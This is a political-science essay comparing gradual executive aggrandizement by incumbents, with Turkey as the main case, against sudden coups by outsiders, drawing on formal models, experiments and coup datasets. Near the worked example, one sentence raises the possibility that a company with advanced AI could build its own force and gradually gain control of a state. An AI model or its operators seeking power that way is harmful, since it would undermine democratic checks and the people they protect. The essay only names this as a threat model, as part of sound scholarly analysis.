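For most of this period, the Turkish case does not show which of Cinar's two conditions mattered. Until about 2010 Erdoğan was popular but the army was hostile to him, so he could not have carried out a self-coup and the lawful route was the only one open. The years after 2016 are better evidence. By then the army was no longer an independent check on him and he had emergency powers, but he still put the new system to a referendum, which he nearly lost. However, his support had fallen to about half the electorate, and he won by methods the early AKP could not have used, which is roughly what Cinar's argument would lead us to expect when popularity declines.

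Even the larger steps left the opposition some room to compete in elections. It won the mayoralties of Istanbul and Ankara in 2019, and won Istanbul again by a bigger margin after Erdoğan forced a repeat vote. In 2023 it lost the presidential run-off by 47.8 percent to 52.2. *Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* reports that the main state television channel gave Erdoğan almost 33 hours of airtime during the campaign and his rival 32 minutes. The CHP came first in the 2024 local elections. The government has since become harsher. *EUPopLink Country report* describes "a full-scale legal assault" on the CHP and a regime that increasingly resembles a closed autocracy.

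### Why a small step can go unopposed

Models of backsliding differ mainly in who is supposed to stop the incumbent. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divides the constraints into vertical ones, from voters, and horizontal ones, from other elites such as courts, opposition leaders, the media or the incumbent's own party. Voters may lack the information or the will to act. Courts and party leaders are usually better informed but have their own interests.

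Their review combines the models into a single framework with an incumbent, a restrainer and an electorate. The incumbent proposes a change of size ρ that would weaken democracy, with ρ = 0 meaning no change. The restrainer can let it pass or oppose it. If she opposes it, she loses c and defeats the change with probability q, which measures her strength. A successful change widens the range of policies the incumbent can impose, makes him harder to vote out, or does both. Afterwards he chooses a policy and faces the voters. Each actor's loss grows with the square of the distance between the policy and what they want.

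A simple case of this framework shows why the size of a change matters. Suppose the incumbent is sure to stay in office and will push policy as far as he is allowed, and the restrainer wants policy to stay where it is. If he starts with no discretion, a change of size ρ causes her a loss of ρ². Opposing the change prevents that loss with probability q, so opposition is worthwhile only if qρ² > c. Any change smaller than the square root of c/q goes unopposed, even though she dislikes it. An incumbent who wants a large change can divide it into steps smaller than that.

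In the same case, though, the steps have to become smaller. If the incumbent already has discretion z, the restrainer loses 2zρ + ρ² from the next change. This loss grows with z, so she will resist a step that she would have let pass at the start. Erdoğan's steps became larger over time, probably because he was also weakening the restrainers. In the framework's terms, filling the courts and buying up the media lowered q and raised c.

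### What voters punish

Svolik ran experiments in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States, the last with Matthew Graham, to find out whether voters restrain politicians who violate democratic principles. The researchers asked representative samples of voters to choose between two hypothetical candidates, each described by policy platform, party and personal characteristics. They gave some candidates, chosen at random, a position that violated a democratic principle. Because the choice was random, the fall in those candidates' vote share measures how severely voters punish that position.

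The measures resembled things that politicians in each country had done or tried to do. The Turkish measures included dismissing government employees who did not support the candidate's party and replacing judges who seemed biased against it. In Venezuela, a candidate might leave the electoral commission biased, bias it further or make it independent. In the United States, the candidates were running for state office, and one measure would reduce the number of polling stations in areas that supported the other party. The wording was neutral, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether a measure threatened democracy.

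Backing such measures cut a candidate's vote share by as much as 35 percent, enough to decide many elections. But the penalty shrank when the two candidates were far apart on policy or party, and when the electorate was sharply divided. In a Venezuelan sample in 2016, a narrow majority preferred a right-wing candidate who would make the electoral commission independent to a left-wing one who would keep it biased, but most left-wing respondents preferred the left-wing one. Among American partisans, only independents who leaned towards a party abandoned their own side's undemocratic candidate in large enough numbers to defeat that candidate.

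On the usual survey questions, strong partisans seem to value democracy as much as moderates do, or even more. Svolik's explanation is that a moderate gives up less by voting for the other side. In a polarized country, a voter who wants to punish the incumbent has to accept a government whose policies he detests, and many voters are unwilling to do that.

These experiments tested single measures, each stated openly at the moment of choice. They did not compare one large violation with the same violation spread over ten years, so they support the premise about small steps only indirectly. If voters forgive an undemocratic measure when the alternative is bad enough, an incumbent who keeps each measure modest and the opposition unattractive has a good chance of surviving every election. The choices were also hypothetical. Real voters may never hear of a measure, and those who do may also hear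 the government's justification for it, which suggests that the penalty is often smaller outside the experiments.

A model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski, which Grillo and colleagues summarise, gives a similar result even when voters want only good policy and do not value democracy for its own sake. In each period the incumbent can add to an electoral advantage that never shrinks. Voters who prefer him to the likely alternatives keep supporting him as the advantage grows, because they see little need to replace him later. Very unpopular incumbents also subvert democracy in this model, since voters will desert them anyway and they can keep office only through manipulation. Popularity may therefore affect how an incumbent takes power without making him less likely to try.

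### Why a far-sighted court may approve each step

Judges can look ahead and, unlike voters, are not choosing between parties, but the court modelled in *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) gives way even though it foresees everything.

In the model, an executive's authority over an area of policy is a number from 0 (none) to 1 (complete control). The executive always wants more and may claim it in each period. If the court upholds the claim, the new level becomes a permanent precedent. If the court overturns it, authority stays permanently at the level already reached. The court prefers a limited level, κ, but events such as a war, a natural disaster or a deep recession can raise its preferred level in a given period by θ.

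The court can stop an executive who claims full authority at once. Its ruling on such a claim permanently fixes authority at 1 if it agrees, or at the present level, a, if it refuses. The court therefore compares the two levels over both the present emergency and the whole future. It agrees only if θ is at least ((1 + a)/2 − κ)/(1 − β), where β is the weight it puts on the future. In ordinary times θ is below this threshold, so the court refuses.

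A very small claim, by contrast, does almost no harm today, while refusing it would fix authority at its present level and leave the executive unable to respond to some future disaster. The harm from refusing never falls below a certain amount, however small the claim, so there is always some claim the court prefers to uphold. The executive never asks for more than the court will accept, because one refusal would end all future growth in its authority. Authority rises towards 1 with certainty, and in equilibrium no court ever rules against the executive.

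The court gives way because its only way to check the executive is too drastic to use. Howell and colleagues also try a milder rule, under which the court rejects only the claim before it and anything larger, and find that the court behaves in much the same way. Elections do not help much either. In the model, the prospect of a rival inheriting new powers stops executives from building them only if incumbents are quite likely to lose office.

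The model overstates the result for real courts because it assumes that judges cannot withdraw a power once they have granted it, and that parliament, parties and public opinion play no part. The result also depends on emergencies so severe that the court would want the executive to have full authority. Where judges don't expect such emergencies, the case for flexibility is weaker, and so is the incumbent's advantage. Malawi's courts did stop attempted power grabs. The model matters most for the argument because it doesn't depend on divided opponents. Even a single honest, far-sighted judge can have good reasons to approve every step.

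### Should opponents resist the first step?

Opponents outside the courts usually have less reason to protect the executive's flexibility. If they can see where a series of small steps leads, they should judge the series as a whole and resist at the beginning, when the incumbent is weakest. In 2006 Turkey's opposition still had an independent president, senior judges and much of the press on its side, but by 2014 it had lost most of them. The simple case above, in which small changes go unopposed, assumed a restrainer who looked only at the change in front of her, so the incumbent's advantage in that case is unsurprising.

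This objection is weakened by the fact that opponents rarely know where the series leads. A model by Caterina Chiopris, Monika Nalepa and Georg Vanberg, also in the review by Grillo and colleagues, contains two types of incumbent. A "closet autocrat" wants power for its own sake, while an ideologue wants only the policies that a reform would allow. Voters cannot tell them apart, so they re-elect any incumbent whose reform stays below a certain size. The more common they believe autocrats to be, the lower they set this limit. Both types may then propose the largest reform that voters will accept. In that case, voters learn nothing from the proposal about which type they face, and they may regret their choice later. They could set a stricter limit, but they would then also lose reforms they want.

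Turkish voters were in a similar position in 2010. The amendments curbed an army that had repeatedly removed elected governments, and the EU approved of much of the package. People who warned about the changes to the courts were right, but the evidence at the time was also consistent with a reformer trying to end the army's hold over politics.

Voters also tend to doubt opposition leaders' warnings, even accurate ones, because those leaders gain if the incumbent falls. In a model by Michael Miller, voters cannot see whether the incumbent is subverting democracy and depend on the opposition to tell them. An opposition that expects to lose the next election has a reason to raise false alarms. Paradoxically, Miller finds that when voters are more willing to mobilise for democracy, the opposition is more tempted to raise false alarms, and the incumbent then attempts more power grabs.

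Early resistance can help the incumbent, depending on its form. Matthew Cleary and Aykut Öztürk conclude in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* that irregular attempts to remove an incumbent, which are especially likely after the opposition has lost an election, contribute to the breakdown of democracy, while moderate responses buy time until the next election. In Turkey, the army issued an ultimatum in 2007 that, according to Somer, undermined the democratic legitimacy of the protests taking place at the same time. Opponents who agree that an early step is dangerous may therefore still disagree about whether to answer it in court, in the streets or at the next election. Haggard and Kaufman (2021), who studied 16 cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, write that incremental abuses "divide and disorient oppositions", and count them among three main causes of backsliding, along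 with polarization and the ruler's control of the legislature.

Polarization offers another answer to the objection, one that applies even when voters know exactly what the incumbent is doing. Svolik points out that Hungarian and Turkish voters had years of warnings from the press and the opposition, and that large majorities in Turkey and Venezuela still said they supported democracy. Ignorance and indifference therefore explain little. Many supporters foresaw at least some of the damage and judged the other side worse.

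In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato (2020) offer a less intuitive reason why resistance may fade. In their model, citizens judge a leader partly against what they expected from him. A leader who openly challenges a democratic norm makes people expect the worst, and if he then partly retreats, they feel relieved and support him more than if he had never started. Their example is Matteo Salvini, Italy's interior minister until 2019, who attacked judges and threatened to withdraw a critical journalist's police protection. The judges' rulings stood, the journalist kept police protection, and Salvini rose considerably in the polls. The effect occurs only if citizens are unsure what the leader wants. The model also implies that polarization can make attacks on democracy less likely, because people with fixed loyalties feel less relief. This contradicts Svolik's conclusion,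 and one politician's poll ratings cannot settle the disagreement.

Early resistance may still be useful despite these replies. *Democracy in Trouble*, which pairs democracies that survived aggrandizement with similar ones that did not, found that incumbents in the survivors lost office because of their own serious blunders. If so, opponents who keep elections meaningful for long enough may benefit from an incumbent's mistake, roughly as Orbán's opponents did.

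Turkey also suggests that the premise should be limited to united resistance. Erdoğan's gradual method kept his opponents from coordinating, but many of them still resisted. About ten million people joined the protests that began over Gezi Park in 2013, members of parliament chained themselves to the podium, and the courts blocked laws. Opposition parties did not lead the Gezi protests, saying they feared dividing the movement, and in 2017 they appealed against the referendum count through official channels without calling their supporters into the streets. Somer finds that resistance inside parliament rarely connected with resistance outside it.

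## Why actors without the office tend to strike all at once

Erdoğan relied on steps that only people in government can take, such as drafting laws, naming judges and calling referendums. A general, rebel commander or businessman who wants to run the country cannot take them. According to the argument's third premise, a half-finished attempt also exposes these outsiders. This premise fits soldiers well but rebels only partly. For private actors, it mostly implies that they will not try to seize the state at all.

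### Soldiers

Coup plotters are outsiders only in the sense that they don't hold executive office. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, notes that soldiers and other elites within the state carry out coups, while opposition groups without a share of power fight civil wars. A colonel commands armed men, can lawfully move them from one base to another, and may have good reasons to be in the capital, but he can't lawfully give any order that brings him closer to becoming head of government.

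An officer might try to take power slowly by placing friends in important units over several years, but the ruler can dismiss him. According to Sudduth, rulers who fear coups have intelligence agencies watch for plots, move commanders often between posts, purge rivals, and set up separate forces that can oppose the regular army. The officer would have to survive all of this while he prepares, and any friend he recruits may report him.

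Idi Amin could build up strength quietly in Uganda's army, but he could not become president gradually. According to Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, President Milton Obote complained that even he did not know the size and composition of the army under Amin. When Obote tried to remove him from his command in 1971, Amin overthrew him. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* gives this as an example of a coup for self-preservation, and Sudduth notes more generally that measures against coups can provoke them, because officers may act before the ruler weakens them.

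An unfinished coup is dangerous because of how other officers choose sides. In *Seizing power*, which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, the political scientist Singh describes a coup as a coordination game. In such a game, according to a definition quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Singh rejects the ideas that a coup is a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election won by the more popular one. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, as Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. They joined the side they expected to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. Plotters therefore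 try to make their victory look certain. They seize the radio station and announce that the army is already with them, or they gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed, and count on nobody objecting. In Davidson's example on AXRP, a plotter with a tenth of the army defeats an incumbent whom two thirds of it would prefer to keep, because the officers in that majority cannot find out how many of their colleagues agree with them.

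A coup that stalls loses this appearance of victory. In February 1936, junior officers in Japan led more than a thousand soldiers in an uprising in Tokyo, assassinated political and military leaders, and occupied much of the city centre. By Orbach's account, some undecided officers began to think in the first hours that the rebels would win. But the rebels became timid whenever they met senior officers, and once the coup stopped advancing, their allies among the generals withdrew. By the third and fourth days, the army as a whole had turned against them and their soldiers were deserting. The plotters against Hitler in July 1944 lost supporters within an afternoon, after they failed to capture the radio stations and after Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced that Hitler was alive. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but his misinformation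 campaign left them almost certain that their troops would not obey. They called off the attack on parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

Orbach, a historian, doubts that beliefs matter as little as Singh says. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out the many coups before 1950. In Tokyo, the emperor's order to put down the rising decided the outcome, because officers who regarded him as divine could not defy it. In Germany, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived. These are good objections to Singh's account of why officers expect one side to win, but they do not show that delay is any safer. In both countries, the ruler's side used the time to get its message out.

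Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 suggests that plotters now have even less time. They captured a television station and announced their victory, as Singh would have advised. Erdoğan then spoke to the nation through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup. In a country with many channels and social media, plotters are unlikely to silence the government for long.

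Coup-makers who fail often face prison, exile or death, while *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that the consequences are generally milder for incumbents who try and fail to overstay their terms. About half of the 491 coup attempts since 1950 in the dataset it uses succeeded, which suggests that plotters wait for good odds. But the dataset covers only overt attempts, so it omits plots that the ruler breaks up at the planning stage, and slow plots are probably the most likely to end that way. Records of coups may therefore make outsiders look faster and more successful than they are.

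Armies have slower ways of gaining influence, but these do not make an officer head of government. They can demand money and autonomy in return for suppressing unrest, or they can decline to protect a ruler from it. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* treats the latter as a second form of disloyalty, alongside the coup. Tunisia's small and poorly funded army abandoned President Ben Ali in this way in January 2011.

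Soldiers who do win the office often begin to move gradually. Elischer, in *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies*, observes that many juntas since 1990 have held multiparty elections, rigged them, and amended constitutions to strengthen the executive. In Thailand, where the army took power again in 2014, junta appointees wrote the 2017 constitution. The junta formed its own party for the 2019 election, and after the vote a military-appointed electoral commission changed the formula for distributing seats in that party's favour. Such cases support the premise better than the failed coups do, because the same organisation acted suddenly without the office and gradually with it. The contrast is not complete, since some of these regimes, such as Egypt's, also used large-scale violence.

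### Coup-makers and rebels

Whether a challenger can attempt a coup depends on how close he is to the centre of the state. The political scientist Philip Roessler developed this argument from cases in sub-Saharan Africa. In his account, allies who have taken power together share control of the army, and none can credibly promise not to use his share against the others. Each therefore puts trusted people into important posts for protection. The others see this as preparation for a coup, so all have a reason to strike first. Often the ruler strikes first, by purging his former partners and their ethnic group from the government.

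The purge makes a coup by the former partners less likely, since they no longer have soldiers near the palace. But they still have followers and experience of organising, and Sudduth adds that they can offer neighbouring governments inside information in return for money and arms. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, tested the argument with a dataset on ethnic groups' access to power and his own data on the ethnicity of the people behind coups and rebellions. In the first three years after a purge, a ruler's former co-conspirators and members of their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime. Because the comparison follows the same groups before and after, it is good evidence that losing their place in the regime changes how they try to take power. But a purge also gives its victims a new grievance, and the figure doesn't separate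 the effect of that grievance from the effect of losing their place.

Sudan is one of Roessler's main cases. President Omar al-Bashir and his ally Ali Osman Taha feared that the network of the Islamist leader Hassan al-Turabi would take over the central government, and the regime split along ethnic and regional lines. Bleck (2020), reviewing Roessler's later book in *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, explains that the split left the regime without the local intermediaries who had helped it contain an earlier rebellion in Darfur. War broke out there in 2003.

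Roessler and Ohls, in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that a ruler will share power with a rival group, and reluctantly accept the risk of a coup, if the group is strong enough to retake the state from outside. According to Paine, they measure that strength by the group's size and its closeness to the capital. The groups that rulers can exclude with less risk therefore tend to live far from the capital, so geography adds to the effect of political distance.

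Other defences against coups may have similar effects. Powell studied 49 African states between 1970 and 2000 and compared the risk of a new civil conflict with the number of ground forces, such as presidential guards, that could oppose a coup. The estimated risk was 1.1 percent a year with one such force and 5.9 percent with four. He argues that these forces take equipment from the regular army and are then kept out of the fighting. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, for example, refused to send his better-trained presidential division against rebels. The estimates are imprecise, and three of Powell's seven versions are significant only at the 10 percent level. Sudduth also reports that the number of such forces had no effect on coups in an earlier study by Powell. Roessler's data on purges are therefore better evidence that rulers reduce the risk of a coup by accepting a higher risk of civil war.

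Roessler's distinction between coup-makers and rebels does not cover every case. Some soldiers start civil wars directly, according to research by the political scientist Theodore McLauchlin described in Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II*. This can happen under personal rulers who have protected themselves well against coups, where an officer may hold a state post but have no realistic way to reach the palace. Coups can also lead to civil wars, and Powell gives Côte d'Ivoire in 2002 as an example. Still, in agreement with Roessler, Harkness's *When Soldiers Rebel* finds that aggrieved soldiers turn to coups first, while they still have access to the state's resources.

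Rebels don't fit the claim that outsiders act suddenly very well. After Laurent Kabila's ruling coalition in Congo broke apart, the war that followed lasted from 1998 to 2003, according to Hendrix, which is too long to count as a sudden attempt. Rebels have fewer legal powers than officers because they have no lawful command over anyone, but they control armed followers and often territory that the government struggles to reach.

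This territory makes exposure less dangerous for rebels. A ruler can arrest a colonel on the day his plot is discovered, but a rebel commander has already declared himself and survives as long as the army cannot reach him. An unfinished rebellion is still dangerous, since the army may retaliate against the rebels' home region and eventually win the war. But exposure forces only challengers within the ruler's reach to act quickly. The third premise should therefore apply to coup-makers, and long civil wars should not count as evidence that outsiders take power suddenly. Slow rebels also differ from slow incumbents in that the government resists them with force from the start.

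### Private actors

Business owners, party donors and media proprietors control money, companies and employees, and have more lawful options than soldiers or rebels. They can buy newspapers, finance candidates and lobby ministers, which may give them influence over decisions. But these steps don't give them control of the state unless they win an election and become incumbents. Meanwhile, the government can use its legal powers against their businesses, which are harder to hide than a rebel camp.

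A private actor who wanted to seize the state would first need armed people. He could recruit serving officers, which would make the attempt a military coup with the same risks. Or he could hire fighters, whom he would have to gather, arm and move without a lawful reason. In March 2004, Zimbabwean authorities arrested the British mercenary Simon Mann and dozens of other men in Harare, where they had stopped to collect weapons on their way to stage a coup in Equatorial Guinea.

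Private takeovers of states should be rare at any pace, because most private actors have more to gain from influence. They can build influence slowly and deny it, as the Guptas did in South Africa. Building influence slowly is consistent with the premise, which is only that outsiders lack lawful steps towards control.

### A worked example

An example with made-up numbers shows how the same goal can lead an incumbent and an outsider to different choices. Suppose an actor has power 40 and wants 60. Opponents resist any unlawful step they discover in time, and any lawful step larger than 5.

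An incumbent with usable legal levers can move from 40 to 45, 50, 55 and finally 60. These four lawful steps meet no resistance, while a single lawful step of 20 would. For an outsider, every step is unlawful and carries a 30 percent chance of exposure, which ends the attempt. If the risks are independent, all four small steps stay hidden with probability

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24,

while a single step of 20 succeeds with probability 0.70. The outsider does better by taking everything at once.

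This result assumes that a large unlawful step is no easier to discover than a small one. That assumption favors the single step, since occupying a capital takes more people than bribing an official. The single step is still the better choice if its chance of exposure is below 76 percent. If it were as risky as all four small steps together, the outsider would gain nothing by acting all at once. Singh's account suggests that, for soldiers, splitting an attempt adds a further risk. During each pause, the ruler can arrest the plotters, and other officers can decide that the plot is failing.

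Small steps can also be much harder to detect. If each of four steps carried only a 5 percent chance of exposure, all four would succeed with probability 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the single step. This may roughly describe someone who bribes officials quietly, one at a time.

The incumbent's advantage depends on opponents judging each step separately. If they instead add up the gains and resist once the total exceeds 10, they allow the first two steps, which take the incumbent to 50. They stop the third because it would bring the total gain to 15. The incumbent then has to settle for 50 or attempt the rest unlawfully, and is in much the same position as the outsider, or as an unpopular leader with the army's support in Cinar's model.

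An outsider who could lawfully gain 5 at a time would reach 60 in four steps, as the incumbent does, and would have no reason to risk striking all at once. In the example, the office matters only because it supplies lawful steps. Few outsiders have had comparable steps towards control of a state, though some have found ways to move slowly. A company that could lawfully build up its own force with advanced AI might also have such steps.

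## What counts of coups and takeovers show

If incumbents tend to take power gradually and outsiders suddenly, as the premises imply, the pattern should appear across many countries, not only in well-known cases such as Turkey and Hungary. Several political scientists have counted coups, self-coups and executive takeovers, but their totals often seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things.

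### How democracies have ended

In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) counts 90 breakdowns of democracy between 1789 and 2008. Soldiers ended 55 of these democracies through coups, about twice the 27 that elected incumbents ended through executive takeovers. Of the other eight breakdowns, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

Coups mainly threaten young democracies. In a journal article, Svolik treats consolidation as a quality that nobody can observe directly, and infers it from a large and lasting drop in the risk of breakdown. He finds such a drop for coups after about two decades of democracy, when the yearly risk falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. Over 20 years, a democracy has about a 46 percent chance of falling to a coup at the higher rate and about a 10 percent chance at the lower one.

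He finds no such drop for incumbent takeovers. This fits the premise about legal levers, since an army may lose the habit of intervening, but every new head of government still receives the powers of the office. However, with only 27 takeovers in two centuries, a moderate decline in the risk would be hard to detect.

In a later count for a 2019 article, Svolik classified the 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House downgraded a country from Free or Partly Free. He found 88 executive takeovers and 46 coups. Another 15 cases involved an unelected executive becoming more repressive, 21 involved political instability and 14 involved escalating civil conflict. He could not clearly classify the other 13, but even if all of them were coups, takeovers would still outnumber coups 88 to 59. Before the 1990s takeovers were only slightly more frequent than coups, but since the 2000s they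 have made up four out of five democratic breakdowns.

The order changes partly because the later count starts in 1973 and so leaves out much of the Cold War, when coups were the main way democracies ended. It also counts downgrades, which can be milder than breakdowns. For example, Freedom House downgraded Hungary from Free to Partly Free in 2019, and Hungarians voted Orbán out seven years later.

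Takeovers can also gain a larger share just because coups become rarer. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) followed more than 1,900 regimes, democratic and otherwise, from 1789 to 2016. They found that coups come in waves, with peaks in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s, so the present decline may not last. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups between 1945 and early 2026. The edition that ended in 2023 listed 443, though some of the 29 added since may be older events.

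### Sudden and gradual attempts by incumbents

Because Svolik's takeovers can be fast or slow, his totals don't show which pace incumbents choose. Bermeo counts five self-coups in democracies in the 1990s and only one between 2000 and 2013. But in *What is a self-coup?* (2024), the political scientists Chin and Wright report more self-coups in the past decade than in any other ten-year period since the Second World War. In the Asia Times version, they add that a third of all self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1946 happened in that decade.

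These findings are compatible because Bermeo's period ends roughly where Chin and Wright's decade begins. Chin and Wright suspect that democracies have become less willing to punish coup-makers by withholding recognition, aid or trade deals, and that politics has become more personal. If they are right about the penalties, incumbents now risk less by taking power suddenly, and more of them have done so.

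Scholars also disagree about what qualifies as a self-coup. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with his own research and counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. He excluded another 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria of suddenness, illegality and a direct role for the incumbent. A small change to any of these criteria could alter the total considerably.

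Self-coups are rarer than coups. According to *coups and regimes*, there have been more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, and the 491 coup attempts in that time work out to about 4 per 100 country-years. Goldsmith's 147 self-coups work out to a little over 1 per 100. But a country has only one head of government at a time and many officers who could join a plot, so the average incumbent is much more likely to attempt a self-coup than the average officer is to lead a coup.

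The most careful count of gradual attempts is in Laebens's *Beyond Democratic Backsliding* (2023). She looks for elected leaders who weakened constraints from courts, legislatures and oversight bodies more or less together with those from elections and the opposition, without suspending democratic institutions. She screened countries using yearly expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), such as ratings of judicial independence and media censorship. She then used country reports and other studies to check whether the leader's ambitions explained the decline. This left 23 cases between 1989 and 2019, to which she added three that the screening had missed.

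In 17 of Laebens's 26 cases, the leader had taken office by 2013. Bermeo counts six self-coups from 1990 to 2013, so gradual attempts outnumbered sudden ones by nearly three to one. The comparison is rough, because Laebens includes some mild attempts but leaves out the first leader elected after an authoritarian period. Still, it directly supports the claim about incumbents, because all the leaders compared held office and only the pace of their attempts differed.

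Baturo and Tolstrup's *Incumbent takeovers* covers dictators as well as elected leaders. It lists 495 takeover events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019, or about 1.8 per leader. For each takeover, it estimates the year it began, the time the leader took to reach it and the length of the whole spell. Taking power in steps would produce more than one event per leader, but so would two sudden acts several years apart.

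### How often attempts succeed

About half of coup attempts succeed, but the rate varies greatly between countries. In the *coups and regimes* data, 9 of 13 attempts succeeded in Haiti and none of 13 in Venezuela. The rate also depends on whether researchers include plots that were never carried out. The Cline Center lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, so the success rate is 54 percent without the conspiracies and 41 percent with them.

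Self-coups succeed about 80 percent of the time, according to Chin and Wright. Such a high success rate for a sudden move counts against the claim that incumbents move gradually because it is safer. But leaders probably attempt self-coups only when they expect to win, so the figure overstates an average incumbent's chance of success.

In *coups and autocoups*, Zhu finds a similar success rate in a different set of events. He counts 83 attempts by incumbents between 1945 and 2023 to stay in power beyond their allotted time, mostly by changing the rules on terms. Of the 83 attempts, 64 (77 percent) succeeded. He attributes their advantage over coups partly to their gradual pace and legal appearance, and partly to the incumbent's control of state institutions.

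Zhu's breakdown by method supports the view that incumbents succeed because of the control they already have, more than because their actions look legal. Leaders who made re-election possible, the most common method and one of the milder ones, succeeded in 26 of 37 cases. Those who abolished term limits, declared themselves leader for life, or delayed or cancelled elections succeeded in all 25. Zhu concludes that the outcome depends less on how flagrant the violation is than on whether the leader already controls the army, courts and legislature. Leaders probably use flagrant methods only where nobody can stop them, so these methods may not be safer in themselves. Still, lawful-looking steps cannot be the whole explanation for incumbents' success.

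Zhu's Latin American cases fit the argument about small steps better. Incumbents there often won the right to one more term, but efforts to stay beyond a second met greater resistance and were more likely to fail. In Argentina, a constitutional amendment allowed Carlos Menem a second term, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected his attempt at a third in 1999. The simple model in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* would predict roughly this pattern, because in that model each further step harms the opponents more than the last.

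Laebens's cases show much less success. Of her 26 attempts, 22 had ended by the time she wrote. Only six of those had produced a lasting takeover, in Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary, Nicaragua, Serbia and Benin. Eleven leaders left through ordinary procedures, six after losing an election and five at the end of their permitted terms. Three others stepped down in less regular ways, and opponents overthrew two.

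The gap between 77 and 27 percent comes mostly from different definitions of success. Zhu counts a leader as successful if they obtain more time in office. Laebens considers a takeover complete only when the leader has removed any real prospect of losing power through institutions. Danilo Medina of the Dominican Republic won a second term after a rule change and then stepped down in 2020. Zhu cites him as a leader who secured and completed a second term, while Laebens counts him as one removed by a term limit.

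Laebens also reports that ten of the 16 leaders who had left office later faced legal charges and four went into exile. The comparison of routes based on Cinar's model assumed that failure on the lawful route usually does a leader little harm, because a leader who loses a vote stays in office. That holds for a single lost referendum, but losing office after years of aggrandizement can have serious consequences. Some of the charges were for corruption that predated the presidency, so the attempt to expand power was not always the cause.

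*How democracies prevail* (2021), another study based on V-Dem data, finds a much lower survival rate than Laebens does. It identifies 96 episodes between 1900 and 2019 in which a democracy declined substantially. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19, or 23 percent, stopped short of breakdown. In Laebens's count, democracy survived in 15 of 22 cases, or 68 percent.

Much of the difference comes from the threshold for including a case. *How democracies prevail* includes an episode only if the country's score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by at least 0.10. Laebens reports the change in a related index, for liberal democracy, during each leader's tenure. In eight of her 22 concluded cases, that index fell by less than 0.10 or rose, and democracy survived in all eight. Without them, democracy survived in seven of 14 cases, so the survival rate drops from 68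 to 50 percent.

Other differences between the studies account for the remaining gap. *How democracies prevail* counts declines from any cause, including Mali's, which ended in a military coup in 2012. It also includes the new democracies that Laebens leaves out. Its longer period explains little, since the survival rate was 22 percent before 1993 and 23 percent afterwards. An incumbent who has only begun to weaken checks will therefore probably fail to end democracy, but a democracy that has already declined a long way usually breaks down.

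Neither takeovers nor exits are final. Both studies treat Hungary as a lost democracy, but Orbán's defeat in April 2026 would move him from Laebens's takeovers to her electoral defeats, leaving five takeovers out of 22. She lists Donald Trump's 2020 defeat as an institutional exit, but he returned to the presidency in 2025.

### What the definitions build in

These counts cannot confirm that position determines pace as strongly as they seem to, because the definitions already connect the two.

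| Count | Who acts, by definition | Pace, by definition |
|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne's coups | Soldiers or other members of the state elite | Not fixed, but the attempt must be open |
| Goldsmith's self-coups | The sitting executive | Rapid |
| Laebens's aggrandizement | The elected executive | Gradual |
| Svolik's executive takeovers | The elected executive | Any |

Goldsmith describes ordinary coups as sudden attempts by elites other than the executive. By this definition, a coup cannot be slow or carried out by the incumbent. Counts that use such definitions leave out sudden takeovers by incumbents and gradual ones by outsiders.

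Suppose incumbents make 40 attempts to take power, 30 of them gradual, and outsiders make 60, 40 of them sudden. A list of outsiders' coups and a list of incumbents' gradual takeovers would together contain 70 attempts, all of which fit the claim. Both lists would omit the 30 attempts that contradict it, so a reader couldn't tell from them that 75 percent of incumbents' attempts were gradual and 67 percent of outsiders' were sudden.

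Researchers can reduce the problem for incumbents by adding self-coups back in, as the three-to-one comparison does. They cannot do the same for outsiders because none of these datasets counts outsiders who gain power gradually. Coup records can show that officers who strike openly usually do so at once, but not what proportion of all outsiders act suddenly.

Researchers also miss many failures. Laebens points out that V-Dem's experts rate how institutions work, so their ratings may not fall when a leader tries to weaken a court and is blocked. Her screening narrowly missed Colombia's Álvaro Uribe because one of the declines was too small to be statistically significant. She found him and two others, Hipólito Mejía of the Dominican Republic and Andrej Babiš of Czechia, in other studies. All three had lost power, so adding them lowered the takeover rate from six of 19 (32 percent) to six of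 22 (27 percent). She accepts that there may be more such cases.

The data miss some gradual attempts by incumbents that were blocked. Including them would lower incumbents' success rate, but it would also raise the proportion of incumbents who choose to move gradually, which supports the claim that they tend to do so. Coup records also omit slow plots by outsiders that rulers break up early, and including those would weaken the claim that outsiders tend to move suddenly.

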